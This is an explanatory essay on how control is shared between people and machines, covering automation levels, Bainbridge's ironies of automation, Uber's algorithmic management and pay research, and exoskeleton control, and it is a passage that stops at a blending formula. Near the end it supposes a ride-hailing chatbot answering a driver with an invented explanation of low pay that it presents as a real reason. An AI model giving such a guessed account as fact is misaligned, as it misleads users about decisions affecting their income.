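# How control is divided between people and autonomous machines

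## What it means to share control with a machine

A machine is autonomous to the extent that it can choose and carry out actions without a person's input. But hardly any machine that people call autonomous works alone. People set its goals, approve or veto its actions, help it when it gets stuck and answer for any damage. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and communication scholars all study how this work is divided between people and machines. Much of their vocabulary goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers were giving computers more and more control over chemical plants, cockpits and underwater equipment.

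T. L. Brooks worked on one system of that period, a remote mechanical arm, for a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a laboratory concerned with undersea repairs. One example program took a nut off a bolt. The operator steered the gripper to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and let the computer take over. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set amount, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Otherwise the nut was off, and control returned to the operator. At any moment the operator could take control of the arm by pulling on the hand controller, or freeze it with a stop button.

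If the bolt snaps, its owner will ask the operator, whoever set the resistance threshold, or the company that employs them both for an explanation, even though the computer made the last turn.

Ordinary speech confuses several different ideas. *Control* is the power to determine what a system does, including the power to stop or redirect it, and the operator has it even while sitting still. *Machine autonomy* is how far the machine can choose and act without a person's input. The arm has a little, while it turns a single nut. *Agency* requires more. Jennifer Gibbs and fellow communication researchers define it as the capacity to reflect, adapt and act. The arm acts, and adapts slightly to a stiff thread, but it does not reflect. A *sense of agency* is a person's feeling of controlling their own actions and the effects of those actions. An operator can have this feeling mistakenly, for example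 when the arm's stop button has come unplugged. *Responsibility* concerns who must answer for harm, and it depends on law and contract at least as much as on the machine's design. In the case of the snapped bolt, a client may have set the goal, a programmer may have chosen the threshold and a computer may have decided the last turn, while the operator held the stop button and an insurer pays.

A machine can look autonomous while a person is controlling it. In August 1925 an empty car drove down Broadway in New York, with a man on the running board who kept his hands well away from the controls. Stayton (2015) recounts in *Driverless Dreams* that another man, in a car close behind, operated it by radio. The next year newspapers wrote about a similar car in Milwaukee as if it drove itself, but it had almost no autonomy because a person was still driving it from elsewhere.

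*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that *autonomy* and *trust* change meaning when engineers apply them to machines, and that the new meanings tend to leave out vulnerability. A machine has nothing to lose and punishment does not deter it, so on this view judgement belongs to those who can suffer harm. This is a reason to keep some person answerable even if machines do more of the acting, but it doesn't help decide which person, and most real disputes are about that.

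### Supervisory control, levels and stages

Engineers call the arrangement with the underwater arm *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine does the moment-to-moment work. It suited the sea floor because divers were reaching their depth limits, steering an arm by hand through murky water with delayed signals was slow and clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle one-off repairs alone. The person and the computer could *share* control by working on the same task at once, or *trade* it by handing the task from one to the other. When they traded control, the operator's hand controller stayed still while the computer moved the arm, so the positions of the controller and the arm no longer matched. The system therefore had to realign them at *takeover*, when control passes from machine to person in the middle of a task, before the operator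 could continue.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range from full manual control to full automation into ten levels. In the version that Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer offers no help at level 1, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts automatically, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The step from 5 to 6 matters when an operator is distracted, because the machine waits for approval at level 5 but proceeds without it at level 6.

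A coarser vocabulary has three positions. A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* if they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they do neither. People apply these labels loosely. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for fleets of uncrewed naval boats that assigns a loop position to each of eight levels. At the fourth level, which it classes as in the loop, the machine proposes tasks and the human selects one, but if the human doesn't choose within a preset time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal. Under the stricter definition, that person is on the loop. Describing a weapon or vehicle as having a human "in the loop" therefore doesn't establish what it will do if the human doesn't respond.

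In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A navigation app on a driver's phone, for example, gathers satellite positions and traffic reports and turns them into arrival times without the driver's help, so it rates near the top of the ladder for the first two stages. For deciding it rates about 3 or 4, since it shows a few routes and highlights one but lets the driver choose. For acting it rates 1, because the driver steers. Averaging the four ratings to about 6 would misdescribe the app, because at level 6 the machine acts unless a person vetoes it, and the app doesn't work that way at any stage.

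### The ironies of automation

Levels and stages describe who does what, but not whether the person can do the part that remains. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, is still the classic source on this question. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers automate what they know how to automate, and the operator keeps the rest, which tends to be the difficult work of noticing that something has gone wrong and taking over.

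Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again, yet will have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and it needs better handling than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must step in within seconds does not have that feel. For failures that fast, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic and reliable, and not building the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure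 are unacceptable.

People also struggle to monitor machines. Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the person can judge at most whether the results look acceptable.

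Workers notice when they are losing their manual skills to automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the argument, since operators who keep practising know that they can cope.

As a system becomes more reliable, its overseers become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over, a problem that Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls the automation conundrum. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed poor design rather than the amount of automation, above all machines that give people too little feedback. The two explanations are partly compatible.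 Better feedback would help an operator who has lost track of the process, but it cannot restore manual skills that the operator hasn't used for a year.

A related weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from the failure of attention because a person can be alert, see a wrong answer and still believe it. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite positioning failed and its officers kept trusting the position on their display. People do not always defer to the machine, however. In one early study that Bainbridge cites, operators left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and had the extra work of checking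 the computer.

### One scale or two

Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman goes further and calls the list "mind-limiting", because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more control for one means less for the other. He proposes a chart with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A camera or an elevator can score high on both, since it does a great deal by itself while its users still feel that they are operating it for their own ends. A piano is high on human control and low on automation. Airbags and pacemakers are the reverse, because they must act before anyone could intervene. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and names a danger at each extreme, over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's examples for over-control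 include a case where it is better for a machine to take a choice away, the breath-test lock that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car.

Those who use the chart disagree about its high-automation, low-control corner. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats this combination as a fault, citing trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader can react, which makes the trader's authority meaningless. Shneiderman accepts it for airbags, provided that designers test them with extreme care. He notes that trading crashes have cost billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers can often use good records to repair the damage afterwards, which nobody can do for a passenger whose airbag failed. So whether a person needs the power to step in beforehand depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the result.

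Even with the second axis, the old trade-off between human and machine control still holds for any one choice at any one instant. A photographer who lets the camera choose the exposure gives up control of the exposure but keeps control of the framing and the moment, which most photographers care about more. Shneiderman's objection therefore applies mainly to giving a whole system a single number, and the four stages had already partly addressed it.

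A more damaging criticism is that the levels predict little. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a review of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance, workload and awareness. Only four of the experiments had used participants other than students. When they set the results of those four alongside those of their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, 12 of the 15 correlations were zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method counts any difference short of statistical significance as a tie, and small studies of busy professionals produce many ties. Still, it leaves the levels with little support in the settings where they matter most. Practitioners have also had doubts. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots but dropped them, because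 pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Defenders of levels of automation now claim less for the idea. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about using it in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, uses levels mainly at the start of a project, when a team must work out which functions could go to the person and which to the machine, and adds other methods as the design develops. Van Tuijn and colleagues used a scale in this way for their naval framework. They first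 tried one level throughout, but the naval experts who tested it preferred different levels for different steps. In the revised design, the boats gather and interpret information largely by themselves and propose ranked actions for a human to weigh. They carry out routine manoeuvres without human approval but need it for safety-critical actions. Only four experts took part across the two rounds, so this is a proof of concept at best, but a specification of this kind gives engineers something to build from and lawyers something to examine and challenge.

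### Five questions

Five questions cover more of what matters about a particular machine than a level or a position on a chart does: who sets the goal, who acts from moment to moment, who can step in, how much time and information they have when they do, and who answers for harm.

For the underwater arm, the first three questions are easy to answer. The operator chose the nut, the computer turned it, and the operator could take over the controls or press stop. The fourth is harder, because the operator needs to see the bolt well enough to know when to press stop, and murky water and a delayed signal may make the view poor. The fifth can't be answered by examining the equipment, so the operator's employer and the owner of the bolt would have to settle it through their contract or in court.

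## Ride-hailing drivers and the theory of Gibbs and colleagues

The operator of the underwater arm gave a machine a job and watched it work, but for an Uber driver the roles are roughly reversed. The app offers the driver a trip at a stated price, tracks the car, collects a rating from the passenger and can block the driver from working. Researchers call the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers *algorithmic management*. The driver still does all the driving and can turn down a trip.

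In *Negotiating Agency and Control* (2021), Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues develop a theory of such arrangements, referring to Uber several times. The four, all communication researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought their field had concentrated on one person dealing with one machine and had neglected what happens inside organisations. They looked at 204 conference sessions sponsored by the organisational-communication divisions of two academic associations between 2016 and 2020, and found two on AI or similar technology.

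Gibbs and colleagues mainly argue that people and machines continually negotiate control, each responding to what the other does. They took their framework from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, in whose theory only people can be agents.

### Rules that people make and then live with

Sociologists had long disagreed over whether people's choices make society or society makes people's choices. Giddens's answer, *structuration theory*, is that each makes the other. By *structure* he meant the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, and he argued that people maintain this structure by drawing on it. For example, English speakers have to follow English grammar to be understood, but the grammar lasts only because they keep following it, and when enough of them start to say something differently, the rule changes. Giddens called this the *duality of structure*. People rarely speak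 English in order to preserve it, and Giddens emphasized such unintended effects because they explain how institutions can last or gradually change without anyone planning it.

Researchers were applying the theory to technology at work by the 1980s. In a study that Gibbs and colleagues summarise, Barley followed two hospitals as they introduced CT scanners. The scanners changed the routines of radiologists and technicians and upset the balance of power between them. Studies of this kind treated people as the only agents and technology such as the scanner as part of the structure around them. Gibbs and colleagues argue that this no longer fits a system that assigns jobs and adjusts to the people who take them. They want to count such a system as an agent too.

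Gibbs and colleagues also take three forms of structure from Giddens, including domination and signification. *Domination* is the unequal distribution of resources, including authority over people. Uber, not the driver, decides who may use the app and what each trip pays. *Signification* is the meaning that people attach to a situation. Drivers may see the software as a boss, although it holds no formal position, and then behave as they would around a boss.

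*Legitimation* covers the norms by which people judge conduct. Gibbs and colleagues say little about it, but *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of Uber drivers' pay in Britain, quotes a driver who complained to Uber about the gap between the passenger's fare and the driver's share. As the driver remembered it, Uber ended the conversation by appealing to a norm about consent, that anyone who sees the upfront price and takes the trip has accepted the price.

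Giddens argued that domination is never complete, because those with less power still have resources with which to influence those with more. He called this the *dialectic of control*. An employee may know things that the boss does not, or may work slowly. Gibbs and colleagues give the example of American lorry drivers, whom Levy studied in 2015. Their employers had installed electronic monitors, which produced new measures of performance and gave managers grounds to dispute a driver's account of conditions on the road, but the drivers found ways round the monitors. Gibbs and colleagues extend the idea from workers and employers to people and machines, which is the step critics have most reason to question.

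### What a machine would need to be an agent

Gibbs and colleagues define agency as the capacity to reflect, adapt and act, and admit that this working definition is colloquial. They base it on two criteria from Giddens. *Knowledgeability* is what actors know about what they do and why. *Reflexive monitoring* is keeping track of one's own actions, judging how they turned out and staying aware of the setting.

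Giddens distinguished two ways in which people know what they are doing. *Discursive consciousness* is the ability to understand the purpose of an action and give reasons for it. A driver who avoids the airport on Friday evenings, and can explain that the queue there isn't worth it, is using this ability. *Practical consciousness* is the ability to recognise what a task requires and do it competently, often by habit. The same driver uses it when they slow down without thinking for a bus that is about to pull out. Giddens also held that everyone is unaware of some of the conditions behind their actions and some of the results.

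Gibbs and colleagues argue that machines have practical but not discursive consciousness. They write that current systems "know what they should do, even though they do not yet know why". Uber's software uses records of ratings, locations, trip times and how readily each driver accepts work, and it does so competently enough to run a taxi service. Since Giddens thought that knowledgeability depends more on practical than on discursive consciousness, they conclude that lacking the latter does not exclude machines from the theory.

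Gibbs and colleagues are less consistent on reflexive monitoring. They accept that a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-driving car keeps checking its surroundings and responds to them. But they also hold that the intelligent technologies used in organisations and homes cannot yet monitor their own performance and adapt to it. Elsewhere in the article, they describe algorithmic managers that adjust in real time to what workers do. A system that raises a bonus because the last one failed to bring out enough drivers is, in the ordinary sense, adapting to its own past results. They probably understated how far such systems could monitor themselves, even for 2021.

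Gibbs and colleagues also borrow a scale from systems theory, which is more useful than a yes-or-no test of agency. Reactive systems, at the bottom, respond to cues in fixed ways. A thermostat would be reactive, though most people would not call it an agent. Goal-driven systems pursue goals that others set, and problem-solving systems can also adjust their goals and routines. Self-aware systems rank higher, and systems made up of several selves rank highest. A ride-hailing platform presumably belongs around the goal-driven and problem-solving levels.

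### One driver in the loop

*Rendition*, the turning of human behaviour into data, connects drivers and software. Gibbs and colleagues take the term from Shoshana Zuboff. The software records what drivers do, and the records shape the rules by which it offers work, sets pay and ranks people. The rules then influence what drivers do next, which the software also records. In older studies of office technology, people could use a system in ways its designers had not expected, but the system stayed much the same until somebody changed it. In ride-hailing, the users' own behaviour supplies the data that shapes the system.

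The driver in this example is invented, but the practices are ones that researchers, drivers and regulators have described at Uber over the past decade. When the driver logs on, the app requests a selfie to check that the right person is behind the wheel. The light is poor and the software cannot determine whether the selfie matches the photograph on file, so it sends both pictures to a person elsewhere, who has about 30 seconds to answer yes or no. The driver never learns that this person exists, although the day's income depends on the answer. The answer also helps to train the software.

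A driver might turn down two offers in a row because the pay is too low. Each offer shows the driver's pay but not what the passenger will be charged. If no more offers come for a while, the driver may not know whether there are no passengers nearby or the software has noted the refusals. One driver whom Binns and colleagues interviewed wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" and concluded that it would be better to accept the next job whether it suited or not. Nobody in the workshop knew whether refusals carried a penalty, but the suspicion was enough to change what drivers did. If the driver in the invented example then accepts a poor trip, the software records another example of what that driver will work for.

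Uber has been fairly open about using such records. Its chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

The driver may also be part of an experiment. In *A/B testing*, designers give groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do. Alex Rosenblat, whose book on Uber Gibbs and colleagues draw on, reported that these tests could involve paying one group more than another, offering different bonuses for completing a number of rides, or changing what appears on the screen. Drivers often don't know they are being tested, partly because knowing might spoil the experiment. If our driver compares phones with a friend and finds a different bonus, neither can tell whether it reflects something they did or the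 group they were assigned to. Gibbs and colleagues see this as a gap in knowledgeability. The machine holds the information on who is in which group, while the drivers keep working from practical consciousness under rules that may differ from one phone to the next.

Passengers also rate drivers with stars. A driver whose average is slipping has a reason to be cheerful with everyone, keep quiet when a passenger is rude and apologise for traffic. If the average falls too low, the platform may close the driver's account. Gibbs and colleagues describe this as automatic dismissal, and the practice has since led to a very large fine.

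Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported in August 2026 that the Dutch Data Protection Authority had fined Uber for incidents between 2018 and 2022. Some drivers had temporarily lost access because the software flagged them for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The authority found that others had permanently lost their accounts over low ratings. The French data protection authority, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch one, objected in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions involved no human intervention.

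Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that temporary suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company has also said that it no longer closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did. The Dutch authority has not published how many drivers were suspended automatically, so the scale of the practice remains unclear.

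### Tool, peer or manager

The same system can play different roles for different people. Gibbs and colleagues take this point from Thomas Malone, who ranked the roles of AI from low control to high. A self-driving car is a tool for its passenger and something closer to a peer for other drivers on the road. Project-management software may be a manager for the team whose work it schedules and an assistant for the team's human boss. A ride-hailing app is a tool for the passenger and a manager for the driver. It is presumably also a tool for Uber's staff, who use it to run a workforce they never meet.

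The theory of Gibbs and colleagues improves on asking how autonomous the app is, because the ten-level scale cannot describe a system that gives one person more control by giving another less. For example, a passenger who gets a car in two minutes uses the same software as a driver who has waited an hour for the job.

The person checking selfies does what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri called *ghost work*, small tasks that people do behind the scenes because software cannot do them, or cannot do them cheaply. In the system they described, Uber's identity check used Microsoft's face-recognition software, which passed doubtful cases to these workers. Gibbs and colleagues observe that this reverses the usual relationship, making the person an add-on to the technology. They put Wikipedia at the other end of their range, where people supply the knowledge and judgement and the software mostly stores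 and delivers them.

They also take ghost work as support for Giddens's claim that even people in weak positions can exert agency, because the software still depends on them. This is a stretch. The worker's answer may decide whether a driver earns anything that day, but the worker controls only that answer. The worker has no say over the question, the time limit or what happens afterwards, and cannot ask the driver to step into better light. By the definition in the previous section, each of these doubtful cases has a human in the loop, but that would probably be little comfort to a driver who loses a morning's work through a wrong answer.

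### What the drivers' own records show

Outsiders can rarely see into a company's software, so most research on algorithmic management has relied on interviews, drivers' online forums and experiments with the app. Binns and colleagues instead used records obtained from Uber under European and British law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the records on drivers' behalf, and each reply contained about 40 to 45 files. The researchers pooled the files of 258 drivers in Britain, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and held a workshop with 15 drivers to find out what was worth measuring.

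The drivers most wanted to know about a change in how Uber set their pay. Fares originally depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could work out the company's cut in their heads. In February 2023 Uber announced *dynamic pricing* in London, and by that summer it had spread across the country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now varied separately, according to place, time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber did not disclose. Drivers' weekly reports also no longer showed the passenger's fare.

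After adjusting for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after it. These figures include all the time a driver spends logged in and available, the definition of working time that an employment tribunal used and the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Both sets of figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs.

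The gap between the two measures is waiting time, which Uber does not pay for. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. An idle driver costs the company almost nothing. One driver told the researchers, "They have no cost, but we have cost." Idle drivers also make Uber's service look quicker.

Uber has maintained that its average cut of the fare is stable, and Binns and colleagues agree that the mean stayed at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The cut also tended to be larger on expensive trips, so Uber can keep a larger share of total fares even when its average percentage is stable. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is still 25%, but Uber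 keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 at a flat 25%. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), Binns said that the more the customer pays, "the less the driver actually earns per minute".

The researchers estimate that Uber kept £11.70 for each hour of a driver's work after the change, before its other costs, up 38% from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022. They do not say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

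Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour after it and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Hours and years of experience did not explain the difference, though the drivers whose hourly earnings rose had accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

Binns and colleagues also tried to measure something close to Giddens's practical consciousness, the feel drivers develop for which trips are worth taking. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and had it predict what trips in a later year would pay. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative numbers are worse still. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored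 minus 54 for 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned over the years might no longer help them.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Models trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, about as high as models usually scored before the change. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns worthless, those models should have failed too. Such large swings in the scores suggest that quirks in the records or the models account for part of the collapse. A model trained on 2023 also did well on 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern if Uber leaves it unchanged for long enough.

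The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns against the company's practices, so they may have had more trouble with it than most. A before-and-after comparison also cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers at the workshop complained of a large influx of new drivers at about the same time, which would lengthen the wait for jobs under any pricing system. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that the company did not accept the findings. The evidence is strongest for the finding that matters most for control, that drivers could no longer see how a fare was divided after 2023. This finding hardly depends on the sample.

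### How drivers push back

Drivers began by asking passengers what they had paid. One driver in the workshop had learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Asking was awkward, but it gave drivers information they could use to argue their case. Uber then banned drivers from asking. In December 2024, it began to show drivers its average cut for each week, though still not its cut for each trip.

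Others have collected the information together. Binns and colleagues describe the Shipt Calculator, a tool that let workers for an American delivery service pool their pay records, and FairFare, a similar project for ride-hailing. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Those details help a driver decide whether to take a job more than guessing about the software does.

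European drivers have mostly relied on data protection law. Fortune (2020) reported that the App Drivers and Couriers Union had filed a legal complaint in the Netherlands, saying it had evidence of secret driver profiles with labels such as "negative attitude". Also in 2020, a French human rights group complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. That complaint led to three Dutch fines: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the European Union, and the €825 million in 2026 for automated deactivations.

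The dispute over pay is at an earlier stage. ETUC's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025), a notice from the European trade union confederation, announced in November 2025 that Worker Info Exchange International had sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using its dynamic pay system. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that the organisation has since filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The organisation estimates that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, a figure no court has tested. Partington (2026) reported in the Guardian that Britain's Trades Union Congress had called for a ban on dynamic pay.

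One of the legal arguments comes very close to the theory, because the claimants are in effect asking a court to forbid rendition. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that they object to decisions made by software alone and also allege that Uber unlawfully used drivers' past data to train the algorithm that now sets their pay. Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

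This partly fits the dialectic of control, since the drivers had resources and used them. But most of those resources came from outside the app, from data protection statutes, unions, regulators and a few academics, and they take years to have any effect. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that suspended drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". The complaint behind the fine dates from 2020, the decision came in 2026, and Uber's appeal is still to be heard. Calling this negotiation overstates the drivers' influence, because influence that takes six years is of little use to a driver who cannot pay this month's rent.

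### Does the software have agency?

Gibbs and colleagues state that they want to give researchers a perspective, not testable hypotheses. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to contradict, because it can explain both drivers who obey the app (structure is constraining them) and drivers who resist it (the dialectic of control). Kirkwood's later work on exoskeletons draws on dyadic power theory, an account of power between two partners, which is easier to test.

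The loop could in principle be tested. It implies that the rules and drivers' behaviour change each other, so if many drivers in one city began to refuse low-paying trips, pay for those trips should rise there and stay flat elsewhere. Binns and colleagues could observe what happened to drivers when the rules changed, but not how drivers' behaviour fed back into the rules, because that happens inside Uber. That half of the loop is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

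A deeper objection is that machines are the wrong sort of thing to have agency. Giddens's theory reserves agency for people. Actor-network theory, a rival approach, treats both people and objects as participants in a network and gives both agency. In 1999, the information-systems scholar Jones proposed a compromise in which objects have a kind of agency without intention. Rose and Truex, in *Machine Agency as Perceived Autonomy*, reply that this compromise fits neither theory, and propose an explanation of why machines seem to have agency.

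Rose and Truex give the example of a cash dispenser. One day it gives a customer money for lunch with friends, the next day it is out of order, and on the third it works but rejects the withdrawal. To the customer, the machine seems to have made a decision. Anyone who traces the machine's history finds that the decision was the bank's, which had a rule against withdrawals from overdrawn accounts that a programmer wrote into the software. Rose and Truex conclude that a machine's autonomy depends on how people look at it. It seems strong to someone using the finished machine and weak to someone who studies how people built it.

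A human cashier would apply the same rule and refuse the same customer, but might agree to renegotiate the overdraft or break the rule in an emergency. Rose and Truex say human agency differs from machine agency in this ability to interpret a rule or go beyond it, and in intention and will. But they suggest that people would have to grant a dispenser agency as well if it could hold a conversation, judge a customer's credit and call the manager about hard cases.

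Their argument works well for ride-hailing when people set the software's rules directly. A driver who stops getting trip offers feels that something has decided against them, while an engineer at Uber may know that a colleague changed a setting that morning. The argument works less well for software that learns. Somebody chose the data and the goal, but perhaps nobody decided that a particular driver should get £9 for a particular trip. The system's history would still show that the company chose to set pay this way.

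Critics can therefore object that talk of machine agency lets managers avoid responsibility. Uber itself dropped the fixed commission, removed the passenger's fare from the weekly report and told drivers not to ask. Other companies have chosen differently. Binns and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of the food delivery company Wolt, whose couriers found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. If the technology caused the harshness, the two companies should be more alike.

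Gibbs and colleagues do account for managers. They write that machines gain agency through human programming and design, that managers use this agency to keep workers from intervening, and that algorithmic systems do not exist outside human control. But they say little about the managers themselves. They do not ask who at Uber chose the minimum rating or what that person hoped to achieve, which a reader who wanted to change the threshold would need to know.

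In practice, one can describe who controls what at Uber without deciding whether software is an agent. The company sets the goals, the software allocates and prices the work from moment to moment, and the driver drives. The driver can refuse a trip or log off, but must decide without knowing the fare or how the software will respond to a refusal. The company can change any of the rules, and has far more information than the driver has. The Dutch authority held Uber responsible for harm and fined it, and the EU's Platform Work Directive adds rules on human oversight, but drivers bear the losses in the meantime.

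Gibbs and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines cannot exercise discursive consciousness because they are unaware of the reasons behind their actions. This claim has dated, because language models now produce fluent reasons for almost anything they do. They therefore meet the half of the definition that concerns explaining oneself to others. The other half requires understanding why one acted, and a plausible explanation is not evidence of that, since a model can generate one that had no part in producing the action. People also give such explanations, and nobody concludes from this that they lack agency.

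The difference would matter a good deal to a driver. Suppose a ride-hailing company added a chatbot to its app, and a driver asked it why a trip paid only £9. The chatbot might reply that demand in the area was low. If it had no access to the pricing software, that reply would be a guess presented as a reason, and the driver would have no way to know it was a guess.

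## Powered exoskeletons and the theory of Kirkwood and colleagues

An *exoskeleton* is a frame that a person wears to support or strengthen their body. Passive exoskeletons have no power source. One, the EksoVest, takes 5 to 15 pounds of the load off people who work with their arms above their heads. Active exoskeletons have motors, and the strongest let a wearer lift about 90 kg.

A powered exoskeleton moves its wearer's body, so a worker can't ignore it the way an Uber driver can ignore an unwanted offer on the phone. Engineers who write about shared control usually mean a person and a machine steering a third thing, such as a robotic arm or a car. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding the Design of Shared Bodily Control via Exoskeleton-based Play* that exoskeletons extend shared control to the wearer's own body. The question of who is in control then applies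 to a single step or the lifting of an arm.

### How a suit follows its wearer

Much of the communication research concerns one suit, the Guardian XO, which the American company Sarcos developed for heavy industrial work. Wilkenfeld, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony*, describe an early prototype. It weighed 158 kg, nearly twice as much as the men who tried it, but it supported its own weight. It had 18 powered joints in the shoulders, elbows, trunk, hips and knees, but the ankles had no motors yet.

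The wearer steers the suit by moving. Sensors called *load cells*, placed where the suit meets the hands, feet, torso and pelvis, measure how hard the wearer is pushing and in which direction. When the wearer starts to raise an arm, the hand presses against the suit. The controller interprets the push as the direction the wearer wants to move, and the motors move the suit's arm that way, which relieves the pressure. Sarcos patented this as "Get-Out-Of-The-Way" control. If it worked perfectly, the wearer would hardly feel the suit, because it would already have moved aside.

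The motors also amplify the wearer's effort by an amount that engineers can adjust. As a hypothetical example, if the motors supplied 19 newtons of force for every newton from the wearer, a 90 kg crate would feel like 4.5 kg.

A simple equation captures the step from force to motion, though the suit's real controller is more complicated:

v = F / b

Here F is the wearer's push on part of the suit in newtons, v is that part's speed in metres per second, and b is a number the engineers choose. If b is 40, a push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, moves the suit's arm at half a metre per second. A smaller b makes the suit feel lighter, because the same push moves it faster.

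Suppose the suit takes a tenth of a second to respond. The wearer is moving an arm at half a metre per second and stops. The motors keep acting on the earlier push for the next tenth of a second, so the suit's arm travels another 5 cm and may drag the wearer's arm with it. The wearer then pushes back, and the suit responds to that push late as well.

Tensing the arm makes this worse. If the suit is 2 cm out of position, a relaxed arm gives way and presses on the load cell with perhaps 10 newtons, which moves the suit at a quarter of a metre per second. A tense arm might press with 40 newtons and move it at one metre per second. These figures are also invented, but they suggest a physical reason why wearers repeatedly told Wilkenfeld and colleagues that the suit behaved better when they relaxed.

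Engineers often describe shared control in general with a blending formula:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

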